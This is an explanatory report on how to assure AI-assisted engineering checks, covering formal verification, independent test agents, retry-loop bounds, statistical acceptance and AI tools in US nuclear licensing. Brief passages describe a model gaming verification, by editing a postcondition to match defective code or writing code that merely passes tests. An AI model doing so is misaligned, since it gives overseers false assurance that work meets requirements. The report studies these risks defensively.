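CoCoSim had missed a second error because of how it represents numbers. One of the systems picks the middle of three signals by choosing the one closest to their average. ESBMC found a case with signals of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 0.0000000002. When a computer adds these, rounding removes the two small values. Both then appear equally far from the average, and the code returns the smallest signal instead of 2.0. CoCoSim had calculated with exact fractions, so its analysis could be sound for exact arithmetic and still miss an error that rounding causes on real hardware.

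This defect matters only if a sensor could report such an enormous value. An engineer has to decide whether that is possible and state the answer in the precondition. The CoCoSim team made a similar decision when they assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the requirements document didn't mention. Claude did not add that assumption. It also followed the document's description of how the system compares three redundant signals, which was oversimplified and partly wrong.

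An engineer could usefully check SpecVerify's semi-formal description for such problems, but the automated version passes it straight to the next step. Wang, Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that this misses a chance to correct misunderstandings.

Their model is now old, but other models have the same difficulty. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 papers published up to April 2026 and found that models were generally good at writing and repairing formal notation but struggled to get the meaning right. One team it describes had a language model map each element of the code to its counterpart in the formal model. Such a map doesn't establish that the formal model matches the code, but it gives a reviewer specific links to check.

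### Independent tests, and the program that runs them

Tests are easier to read than formal specifications, but they raise the same question because each one contains someone's idea of the right answer. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied what happens when one agent (here, a language model that writes and runs code) builds a program and another tests it.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small web-style services from specifications with ten requirements each, and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the model, the tester, wrote tests in a fresh conversation from the specification alone. Sion and April froze these tests before showing the tester the code, and after that it could only add more. When one of the tester's tests failed, the builder received the input, the observed behaviour and the violated requirement, but not the test itself. Withholding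 the test makes it harder for the builder to write code that merely passes the tests.

Over five runs per service, the builder's own tests found 85.1% of 46 seeded faults and the second copy's tests found 95.4%. Most of the additional faults were in behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The seeded fault tied this key to the login session instead of the user, and the builder's tests never caught it.

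Most of the gain in detection came from tests written before the verifier saw the code. Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5 lowered detection back to 85.1%, so a different provider did not help here. With only one pair of models, the study can't separate the effect of the provider from the effect of the model's ability.

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, depending on the set-up. Most of these required behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of unencodable characters. Sion and April initially counted 323 tests as invalid because they failed even on the reference program, but 282 of them failed because the test harness, the program that runs the tests, called every test without its arguments. The defect was found after the runs, though the builder had already rejected some of these failures and identified the cause. A counterexample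 can thus be checked without trusting the model that found it, but only if the harness runs it properly.

Even a few wrong tests can make an automatic gate unusable, because one wrong test is enough to block a release. With the harness defect removed, only 0.7% of the second copy's tests were wrong, but they still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. If each of 100 tests independently had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 50%. Someone has to trace each disputed result back to the requirement.

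The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so the study did not test the case that matters most for safety, a defective program. Its results therefore cannot show how often the gate would stop one.

### What the 4/δ bound proves

For loops in which a model retries until a verifier accepts the result, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for the number of attempts. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and completing the proof. Every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed attempt leads to another try at the same stage. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and

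expected attempts = 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

If δ is 0.5, the loop needs eight attempts on average. The theorem also states that the loop finishes with probability 1 if δ is above zero.

The 4/δ bound is the average number of attempts, so some loops need more. With δ at 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and a team that set its limit there would stop the 36% of loops that need more than eight to succeed. A limit of 17 would let about 99% of loops finish.

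The result depends on δ being the same at every stage and on every attempt, whatever happened before. Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 simulated trials. All of them finished, and the averages were very close to those given by the formula. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it confirms only the arithmetic and doesn't show that any language model behaves this way. They list tests with real models as future work and accept that δ may change during a run.

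As with retries, the estimate is wrong when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose δ is 0.8 for half of the tasks and 0.2 for the other half. The average δ is 0.5, which gives an estimate of eight attempts, but the two groups need 5 and 20, or 12.5 on average. Several of the published δ values that Dantas and colleagues collect have this weakness. One system proved 47.9% of a set of theorems at the first attempt, but this doesn't mean that each remaining theorem had a 47.9% chance of being proved at the second. If some tasks have no chance of success, the loop never finishes on them, and the average number of attempts is infinite.

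For a defective program, never finishing can be the right outcome. In the brake function example, if the code and the faithful postcondition are both fixed, no number of attempts will produce a proof, because the code does not satisfy the postcondition. If the model may edit the postcondition, it can copy the code's condition into it and finish at once. That change raises δ and makes the loop look more efficient.

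"Verified" in the theorem means that the verifier accepted the result, and the formula does not include the requirement. A team that has measured success rates on its own tasks can use the bound to plan computing time, but the bound gives no reason to believe that the loop proved the right thing. For that assurance, the team has to approve the specification before the loop starts and keep the model from changing it.

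### A wing spar in 17 units

Code is unusual because a tool can run it. Tan tested how far the approach extends in structural engineering by analysing a segment of a wing spar, the main beam along a wing. He divided the work into 17 units and fixed the regime, criteria and tools for each before the run.

An AI system wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software. This task suited a deterministic check because a program can measure geometry and compare it with an approved list of conditions. The generated program's output entered the analysis only after the program had passed all 23 checks, which it did at the first attempt. Established tools did the deterministic calculations without AI. An authorised person had to accept any other material the AI system drafted.

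The stress results turned out differently. Stress-analysis software divides a part into a mesh of small elements and calculates the stress in each. A coarse mesh can underestimate the peak stress, so engineers repeat the calculation with finer meshes until the result stops changing. Suppose the allowable stress is 120 megapascals and three successively finer meshes give peak stresses of 100, 109 and 117. All three results are below the limit, but they are still rising, and a fourth, finer mesh might give a result above it.

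Tan specified in advance what evidence of mesh convergence he would require. The calculated stresses were favourable, but that evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement. A gate that only checked whether the stress was below the allowable value would have passed them. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the check would have omitted part of what engineers mean by an acceptable stress.

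Every guarantee in the framework also assumes valid inputs, including correct units and a known source. For instance, the 23 geometry checks could not detect a load mistakenly entered in pounds-force, so another component has to catch that error.

Tan describes the study as author-led and limited in scope. He does not claim that the whole workflow is dependable, that the spar is structurally safe, that the process is fit for certification or that it saves work. A single program passing at the first attempt also does not show how often the 23 checks would pass a defective one. A team would have to deliberately introduce defects into the geometry to measure that, as it would when testing any other checker.

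### Which checks can be recast

A check is suitable if a program can decide whether the evidence is right and engineers can agree beforehand on what the program should test. Both conditions hold for many flags but for far fewer passes.

| Engineering check | Evidence the model can supply | What remains for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Code against a precise requirement | A failing input, or invariants for a proof | Comparing the formal specification with the requirement |
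| Values and units in a calculation | The line in the source document from which each value comes | Confirming that it is the right document and the right load |
| Contradictions between requirements | A scenario in which two requirements conflict | Deciding whether the scenario can happen |
| CAD geometry | A program that generates the part | Approving the list of geometric conditions |
| Stress analysis | Little, because established tools do the calculation | Load cases, modelling assumptions and mesh convergence |
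| Hazard analyses and safety arguments | A specific omission or a missing reference | Judging the omission, and looking for others |

For the steel bracket, the model could quote the line in the supplier's data sheet that gives the load in pounds-force. A script would confirm that the line exists, convert the load and calculate that the stress exceeds the allowable value. If the script checked every input to the calculation this way, a pass would also be useful evidence, because it would no longer depend on the model noticing a discrepancy. The script would still miss a load that nobody had entered.

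The braking requirements are a harder case. To show that requirements 112 and 287 conflict, the model can name a moment, such as 60 milliseconds after a sensor fails, when the controller must have released the pressure and must still be holding it. A solver can confirm the conflict from formal versions of just these two requirements. To show that no conflict exists among all 400, engineers would need faithful formal versions of every one, along with the facts about wheels and sensors that connect them.

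This approach mostly does not cover hazard analyses. If the model flags a failure as missing from the analysis, a script can confirm that it is missing and an engineer can judge whether it is credible, but no tool can confirm that the list is complete. The same applies to missing load cases and to the assumptions behind a safety argument, so engineers still have to search for these themselves, even when the model supplies evidence for what it flags.

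## Setting the guarantees and keeping them valid

When a model passes a sheet, it often gives no evidence that a program can test. Engineers who skip a sheet because the model passed it are relying on the verdict itself. The team then has to state how many passed sheets may be defective and how sure it is of that figure. A method called statistical acceptance can support such a statement if the team knows the true condition of enough sheets and neither the work nor the checker changes afterwards.

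### How statistical acceptance works

The method accepts only the sheets on which the checker seems most reliable:

1. The checker gives each sheet a score, which should be higher the more likely the sheet is to be sound. The score could be the probability that the model assigns to the word "pass", or the share of repeated runs that end in a pass.
2. The team scores a calibration set, which is a random sample of ordinary sheets that engineers have checked thoroughly and labelled sound or defective.
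3. The team uses these labels to choose a threshold.
4. In daily use, the software accepts sheets that score at or above the threshold. It abstains on the rest, which go to an engineer.

The result is a promise with two numbers in it:

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the defective share of the accepted sheets, and α is the largest share allowed. An unlucky calibration set can make a bad threshold look good, and δ limits the chance of that. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a threshold at which no more than 1% of accepted sheets are defective. The 1% is an average over all accepted sheets, so the defective share could be much higher among difficult sheets.

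Suppose that a team labels 1,000 sheets, finds 50 of them defective and tries three thresholds. These figures are invented.

| Threshold | Sheets accepted | Defective sheets among them | 95% upper bound on the defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 0 | 0.75% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 1 | 0.86% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 4 | 1.3% |

The bounds are the same binomial bounds used for miss rates. The team starts with the strictest threshold, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds 1%, and chooses the one before it, 0.90. At 0.80 the observed share is only 0.57%, but a true share above 1% could easily produce that result.

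The fixed order matters because each extra threshold tested is another chance for one to pass by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis that the error is too high, calculate how strongly the data contradict it, and correct for the number of hypotheses. The simplest correction divides δ by that number, and in the example none of the three thresholds would then qualify. Testing the thresholds in an order chosen before anyone sees the data makes this correction unnecessary, because the team stops at the first failure.

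The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. If it ranks sheets badly, the guarantee still holds, but the software sends more sheets to engineers.

### What such guarantees have achieved

The method is older than language-model judges. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to a program that sorted small photographs into ten categories with about 94% accuracy. They calibrated on roughly 5,000 images, with α at 1% and δ at 0.1%. The program then answered for 79% of a separate set of images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

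Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models choose the better of two summaries, starting with a cheap model and moving to a stronger one when the confidence score was low. They wanted 90% agreement with human annotators, with at most a 10% chance (δ) of missing that target, and used 500 labelled items for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the models met the target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of items. When they instead set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error, without a confidence bound, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

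Stricter error targets are much harder to meet without abstaining on most items. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small open-weight models judge answers to factual questions, searching the web and trying again before abstaining. The average error stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But with a 5% target, the judges gave verdicts on at most 21% of items, and in many combinations on almost none. The guarantee also covers wrong verdicts of both kinds, whereas a safety project needs one for wrong passes alone.

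A 5% target would be useless for most engineering sheets. If 2% of sheets are defective before the check, accepting every sheet unread meets it. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) calls a target vacuous unless it is below the error rate without selection. Showing that the defect rate among accepted sheets is below 1% takes 299 accepted sheets with no defects. For 0.1%, Tan calculates that it takes 2,995, and if the checker accepts only half the sheets, the team has to label about 6,000. Offices whose work is already good therefore have to label the most sheets, because they need lower targets.

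Small calibration sets cause a less obvious problem, because they may rarely yield any acceptable threshold. Balaji shows that

chance that an issued threshold breaks the target ≤ δ / chance of issuing one

If δ is 5% and only one calibration set in ten yields a threshold, up to half of those thresholds could fail to meet the target. The guarantee would still hold, because sets that yield no threshold count as successes. In Balaji's simulations, the procedure broke its target in at most 0.3% of all calibration sets, but in one setting these failures made up 69% of the sets that yielded a threshold. The excess was usually small, at 4–12% of the target. A team can simulate its own procedure beforehand and collect more labels if the procedure would seldom yield a threshold.

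### Minimum coverage and the existing process

A checker could meet the guarantee on errors by accepting nothing. Tan therefore also requires a guarantee on coverage, the share of items that the checker accepts, and both guarantees must hold together. In the example, the team could split its δ of 5%, allotting four percentage points to the error guarantee and one to the coverage guarantee. It could then guarantee that at most 1% of accepted sheets are defective and that the checker will accept at least half of all sheets.

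Some abstention is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share that any method must withhold when the error rate before selection, μ, exceeds the target:

minimum abstention = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 5% of sheets are defective and the target is 1%, a checker that ranked the sheets perfectly and needed no margin would withhold about 4% of them. The example withholds 45% because its scores rank the sheets imperfectly and the confidence bound requires some margin.

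Meeting both promises doesn't show that the new process is as safe as the old one. On the 1,000 calibration sheets, the checker accepts one defective sheet, and an engineer who misses 20% of defects would miss 9.8 of the other 49. In total, 10.8 defects would get through, compared with 10 if the engineer read every sheet. The engineer would have 550 fewer sheets to review. To match the old process, the engineer would have to use the saved time to reduce the miss rate on the remaining sheets to about 18%. If the accepted sheets contained as many defects as the promise permits, the miss rate would have to fall to about 10%.

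For work that an AI system produces, Tan compares the new process with the incumbent one, meaning whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work:

gain ≥ a × (q − η − γ)

Here, a is the share of items that the gate accepts, and q is the incumbent's error rate on those items. The share of accepted items that violate the formal rule is η, and the share that satisfy the rule but not the original requirement is γ.

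The engineers' error rate q refers only to accepted items, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that engineers get 5% of all sheets wrong but only 1% of the easy ones that the gate accepts. If a is 60%, η is 2% and γ is zero, setting q to 5% suggests a gain of at least 1.8 percentage points. With the correct value of 1%, the formula gives −0.6, which does not support a claim of improvement. Tan also assumes that people handle the rejected items as well as they did before, which may not hold if they have seen the AI system's rejected draft.

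### How the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the calibration sheets being a random sample of the sheets to come. New kinds of work break this assumption. Balaji calibrated checkers on school mathematics problems and applied them to other problem sets. The error exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new set was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Kotte found that fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers to new datasets. A threshold calibrated on brackets may likewise fail on pressure vessels.

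One remedy is to calibrate each kind of work separately. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system with one threshold for each known type of input, and a stricter one that applies to unfamiliar inputs and after an alarm. Each type then needs its own labelled sheets. If the software can recognise unfamiliar work, sending it straight to an engineer is simpler.

A change in the defect rate can invalidate the guarantee even if the checker behaves the same. In the example, the upper bound for the chosen threshold is 0.86% when 5% of sheets are defective. If a new contractor's sheets have the same kinds of defect but are defective twice as often, the bound rises to about 1.8%. A team that expects such changes can calibrate for the highest defect rate it considers plausible.

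Wrong labels are dangerous because the people who label the sheets may miss the same defects as the model. If they missed four more defective sheets among the 550 accepted, the correct upper bound would be 1.9%, but the error would not show up in the statistics. For their main results, Badshah and colleagues took the labels from another language model, so those results measure the judges' agreement with that model's labels, which can be wrong. Labels for a safety claim need a more thorough check than the office's routine one, for example by two engineers who work separately with the source documents.

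Updating the model or prompt changes the scores, and the size of the effect is hard to predict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports error rates for new prompts used with a threshold calibrated for a 10% error target. The error was 7.8% with a more formal wording but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Recalibrating for the reasoning prompt reduced its error to 6.7%. By contrast, when Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, the search results had changed considerably but the error stayed within the target.

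The guarantee also fails if people or programs adapt the work to what the checker accepts, because the accepted items then no longer resemble those in the calibration set.

### Why testing cannot show very rare failures

The usual target for the worst failures of an aircraft system is at most about one per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

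Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that using several separately written versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because testing can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with almost no knowledge of a system, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, can give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Justifying much more confidence requires strong evidence from elsewhere, and they concluded that the other sources they examined, such as the development process and experience with earlier products, could not provide it.

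A checker's reliability is measured over defective sheets instead of hours. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million defective sheets checked without a miss, which is more than any design office has. A language model's verdict therefore can't support such a claim by itself, however well the model does in tests.

### One layer does not have to meet the whole target

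If a checker in a design office misses a defective sheet, the aircraft does not immediately crash, because a later review can still catch the defect, a load test may break the part, or a second part may carry the load. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that when engineers have only weak assurance for one component, the rest of the system has to compensate. They note that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements, although that verification consists mainly of code reviews, static analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves.

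That record is a good argument for combining fallible checks, but it is also a reason to be careful about removing one. The checks also have to fail for different reasons. If the test engineers take the load from the defective bracket sheet, the load test repeats the error.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to compensate for a weak component. One is a simple guard that engineers understand well enough to assure strongly, and the other is a second, separately developed component. They expect the second component to make the system safer but to add less confidence, because nobody can assume that the two components fail independently. This applies to two language models checking the same sheet.

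#### The two-channel argument

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses how far a simple guard can help. Channel A is complex and certainly makes errors, but engineers can measure how often. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, which in a design office means stopping the sheet from going further.

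Let channel A be a language model that misses 10% of unit errors. Channel B is a short program that compares every unit on the sheet with the supplier's data sheet. After proofs, tests and review, engineers judge that there is a 1% chance that the program has any fault that could cause a miss. Then

chance that both miss a unit error ≤ 10% × 1% = 0.1%

This product holds even if the program and the model miss the same defects, because the 1% is the probability that the program is faulty, not its miss rate. The program is either faulty or not, whichever sheet comes next, so a fault is no more likely on the sheets that the model misses. The bound is also cautious, since it assumes that a faulty program misses every defect that the model misses.

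Someone must be able to argue seriously that channel B is perfect, so channel B can't be another language model or an engineer. Perfection covers only the rule that the program tests, so this program doesn't help detect a missing load case. The 1% is a judgement about a single program, and ordinary testing can't measure it directly.

Doubts about the two channels may also be linked. The supplier's data sheet could itself be wrong, for instance, and then both would pass the sheet. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability that such a shared problem exists. In the worst case the bound becomes roughly

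C + (10% × 1%)

If C is 1%, the result is 1.1%, about eleven times the original figure. More work on the model would hardly change the result, so the team should work on the source documents and the formal rule instead.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

Calibration applies to one configuration, so the team should freeze the model version, prompt, settings, surrounding software and threshold. If a supplier hosts the model, the team can rerun a small fixed set of sheets every day and compare the scores with earlier ones. A shift beyond the normal variation between runs means something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the error rate is still acceptable.

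After any change, the team should repeat the full calibration. This takes less effort than the first calibration because the labels remain valid as long as the work is the same, so the team only has to run the new version on the old sheets. If the team tests several versions on the same set, it should either use a smaller δ for each, as it would when testing several thresholds, or add newly labelled sheets.

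#### Seeded defects in live work

To detect problems that develop after calibration, the team can add sheets seeded with defects to the live queue. These should be copies with their own identifiers, which the release software always blocks so that no seeded defect can reach a real part. Someone who does not review sheets should keep the list of these copies. If engineers also receive some of the copies, the team can also use them to check whether the engineers' checking has become less thorough.

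A simple rule might be to use 20 seeds a month and raise an alarm if the checker misses five or more. If its true miss rate is still 10%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate has risen to 30%, there is a 76% chance of an alarm in any month. These figures assume that misses are independent, so the seeds should come from different sheets and templates.

#### Audits and defects found later

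Seeds represent only defects that somebody thought of, so engineers should also recheck a random sample of accepted sheets. These audits build up evidence slowly. If the checker accepts 550 of every 1,000 sheets and engineers recheck 5% of those, the checker has to process nearly 11,000 sheets before engineers have rechecked 299.

Kotte tested a monitor that rightly certified none of the 16 transfers to new datasets. However, that monitor receives the correct answer after every item, and an office that has stopped checking accepted sheets doesn't have those answers.

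The team should also trace every defect found in manufacturing, testing or service back to the checker's verdict and configuration. If 1% of accepted sheets were defective, the chance of 11 or more defective sheets among 550 would be only about 2.5%. People find only some of these defects, often years later, so the team should investigate long before it has found 11, and a single severe defect may be reason enough to stop relying on the checker.

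#### Withdrawing reliance

The project should decide in advance what ends its reliance on the checker, because a team that depends on the saved time will be tempted to explain away an alarm. Reasonable triggers include an unapproved configuration change, too many missed seeds, a severe defect in an accepted sheet, and a kind of work that the calibration set did not contain.

The software should then send every sheet to an engineer. A stricter threshold, as in *SHIFT-JEV*, may not be enough in safety-critical work, because whatever caused the alarm may also have made the scores unreliable. Engineers should also recheck the sheets the model has accepted since its last successful test. This requires enough engineers who still know how to do the full review. If the project has used the checker to reduce their number, it may have no safe way to stop using it.

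### Minimum evidence for each role

How much of this a project needs depends on what the verdict may change. The table is a synthesis of the evidence, not a standard, and a project still needs any tool qualification that a standard requires.

| Role | Evidence before use | Evidence during use | Reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra check** on sheets that engineers also review in full | A false alarm rate that engineers can handle, and a seeded trial without a large fall in what they find themselves | Engineers' verdicts recorded before they see the flags, and their results on seeded sheets | Engineers find fewer defects, or dismiss flags unread |
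| **Filter** for another tool's alarms | An upper bound on the share of real defects it dismisses, for each severe class | Random rechecks of dismissed alarms, all of which stay on record | A severe defect among the dismissed alarms |
| **Replacement** for an engineer's check | An upper bound on the defective share of accepted items, a minimum coverage, a comparison with engineers on the same items, and later checks that fail for different reasons | Live seeds, random audits, tracing of defects found later, and enough engineers to resume the full review | Any trigger agreed in advance |
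| **Gate** for AI-generated work | A deterministic test wherever one exists. For the rest, the same evidence as for a replacement, measured on this generator's output with its retry limit | The same as for a replacement, plus acceptance and retry rates, with recalibration after a change to the generator or the checker | Any trigger agreed in advance, or an unexplained change in the acceptance rate |

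## Applying the tests to nuclear plant and reactor licensing work

AI tools already handle safety paperwork at many US nuclear plants. An October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that such tools had been offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them. The evidence needed to rely on a tool depends on what its output changes and who would notice if it missed a problem. Public accounts describe the tools' work in some detail but rarely report how often they are wrong.

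### Searching and drafting are not checking

| Task | What the engineer receives | What a miss looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Passages and a summary with citations | A relevant record that the search does not return |
| Drafting a document | Text to correct and approve | A limit or hazard that the draft leaves out |
| Sorting problem reports | A category and a recipient for each report | A safety problem sorted as a minor one |
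| Checking a design | A flag or a pass | A defective design that the tool passes |

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) is a search tool that answers questions in plain language, cites the source records and finds accounts of past events at other plants. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), made it available across the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Austin's (2026) slides for an NRC symposium in March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, label every screenshot as unverified output.

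A search tool acts as a checker when someone relies on an empty result, even though the tool gives no verdict. For example, an engineer might ask whether a type of valve has ever stuck open, get nothing relevant back and leave that failure out of a hazard analysis. The engineer can use citations to verify the records the search found, but not to discover any it missed. A plant could measure how often the tool misses records by asking it questions for which the plant's engineers already know all the relevant records.

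### Sorting condition reports

Staff at a nuclear plant write a condition report about anything that might be a problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault. Someone then decides how serious it is and who should deal with it. Nuclearn's CAP AI automates this sorting and serves roughly half of the US nuclear fleet, according to SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*. In one case, CAP AI and a related maintenance tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 reports and saved over 5,600 hours of engineers' time, with a claimed accuracy of 99.95% in "regulatory-critical decision support".

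These figures come from an investor, not from a plant operator or regulator. The 87% may also be unusually high, since Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes about 50% automated screening when it estimates time saved.

For the automated reports, the tool replaces a person's judgement. In Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*, Nuclearn co-founder Jerrold Vincent says that a team of people used to do this job and that the platform can do it automatically. IEEE Spectrum stresses that the output of the Nuclearn and NIVA models goes to humans and that the models are kept out of plant operations. This gives some protection, but a person who receives a report already sorted as minor has little reason to question it.

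The accuracy figure doesn't show how many safety problems the tool missed. If it applies to the roughly 33,000 automated reports, about 17 decisions were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that all 17 were serious safety problems sorted as minor. The tool then missed about 5% of the serious problems if 1% of the reports were serious, and about half if only 0.1% were. If all 17 were instead minor reports marked as serious, it missed none. The figure also depends on who decided which answers were right.

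Routing errors are probably easier to catch than severity errors. A department that receives someone else's report can send it back, but a report that marks a serious fault as minor may wait in a queue until the fault recurs or an auditor happens to sample the report.

A plant could look for these errors and still keep most of the time that automation saves, which is about 10 minutes per report. Rechecking 2,995 randomly chosen automated reports would be enough to show an error rate below 0.1% if none is wrong. Even at 20 minutes each, this would take about 1,000 hours, less than a fifth of the total time saved.

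But 0.1% of 33,000 is 33 reports, so the plant also needs a test made up only of reports of serious problems. Its archive is an unusually good source because it contains reports that staff wrote before anyone knew how serious the problem was. Nuclearn trains models on each customer's data, so the test has to exclude any report used in training.

### A licence document in a day

The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The department can authorise demonstration reactors itself, but a commercial reactor needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents. Gordian converted the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into sections equivalent to those in an NRC application. The reactor is hypothetical, so the result did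 not affect a real plant.

In this test, Gordian drafted the text and checked the source material for missing or incomplete information. The department says that it identified such gaps "comprehensively", in effect claiming that it missed few or none.

An unnamed expert reviewed the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was chapter 5 of an application, and the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first issue). Neither account gives how many gaps Gordian found, missed or reported wrongly. The department was still developing a rubric for grading the tool's performance.

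Gaps are hard to score here because the source documents were preliminary. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the output was incomplete because the inputs were, not because the tool had failed. That may well be true, but without a list of the gaps, nobody can tell which items were absent from the sources and which Gordian missed. The department plans a pilot with approved safety analyses. The team could delete known items from those analyses and check whether Gordian reports them as missing.

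The spokesperson also said that Gordian needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. For example, a hypothetical plant might normally run at a pressure of 6 to 7 megapascals and have a safety limit of 8.5. If a draft swapped these figures, a script that checked only whether each number appeared in the cited source would miss the error, so an engineer has to check what each number means.

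The one-day figure covers only the drafting. An expert who could properly review 20 pages a day would need another two working weeks for 208 pages. That could still save time, but much less than comparing one day with four to six weeks suggests.

The department also plans an AI reviewing agent that would compare documents with NRC guidance and confirm they are ready to submit. Because the agent would be a gate, the department would need to know its miss rate and how much its errors overlap with Gordian's.

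### Errors in a separate laboratory test

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different tool in more detail. At Idaho National Laboratory, the team used Microsoft software running GPT-4o to draft the introductory chapter of a safety analysis for a facility that tests small reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside.

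The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given pressure, but the draft gave the limit as 10,500. A building that leaked 8,000 would have passed under the draft despite exceeding the real limit. A script could catch this error by comparing the number with its source.

Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter also found features that belong to other types of reactor, including emergency core cooling and control with boric acid. One reviewer objected that the chapter stated a power of 600 megawatts, when the facility is designed for reactors of up to 20 megawatts.

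The software could not read tables or images in the source documents, so the draft also omitted parameters that appeared only there. Its function for validating a whole document was not working. The software splits source documents into passages before searching them, and when it was set to make passages that did not overlap, the draft did not reliably cover the cooling systems. When it was set to accept less relevant passages, the draft included plausible features that were not clearly in the sources, such as a secondary control centre.

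Newer models did better on the one section that Sinha Roy and colleagues used for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both gave the correct leak limit and scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness. But GPT-5.2 did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A high score for factual correctness is therefore little evidence that a draft includes everything essential.

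The analysts estimated, without a timed comparison, that the draft would halve the time needed to write the document. The evaluation was qualitative, so it provides no miss rate for the tool or for the people who reviewed its output.

### TerraPower's design checks

Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor developer TerraPower, said on 15 October 2026, "We're using AI itself to check our plans, check our designs," Cowboy State Daily reported. He was speaking at the site of the company's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming. He added that AI, used carefully, makes paperwork such as NRC permits more efficient. In the reported remarks, he does not say which designs the AI examines, what it looks for, how often it is wrong or who reviews its findings.

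TerraPower's claim about its AI could describe anything from a program that compares dimensions between drawings to a chatbot that comments on reports. NRC rules require people other than the original designers to verify a safety-related design, so the AI is presumably an extra check. TerraPower could support its claim by stating whether the human verifiers record their conclusions before seeing the AI's findings, and how many deliberately planted defects the verifiers and the AI each find.

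In the same article, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, says her group tests its AI tools on calculations whose answers it already knows. To measure how often the tools miss errors, the group would also have to give them flawed calculations to check.

### Is writing the document part of the safety work?

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that generative AI should not write licensing documents because writing them is part of making a plant safe. In their view, licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Engineers gain that understanding by working through the hazards, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe. A company that generates the text may produce the document without gaining that understanding.

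Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that expert review would solve the problem of errors in AI-written licensing documents. A model can write convincing text that misstates a dose limit or omits a requirement, and automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept it. They expect that a review careful enough to catch these errors would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on time is indirect, because it comes from a study of experienced programmers, who worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The Idaho analysts expected a large saving, but nobody timed them, so the question is still open. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that the smallest mistake in licensing can have catastrophic consequences. This is possible, but they understate the protection from later reviews and from plants' several physical barriers against a release of radiation. The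 point about understanding is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the drafts contained no errors.

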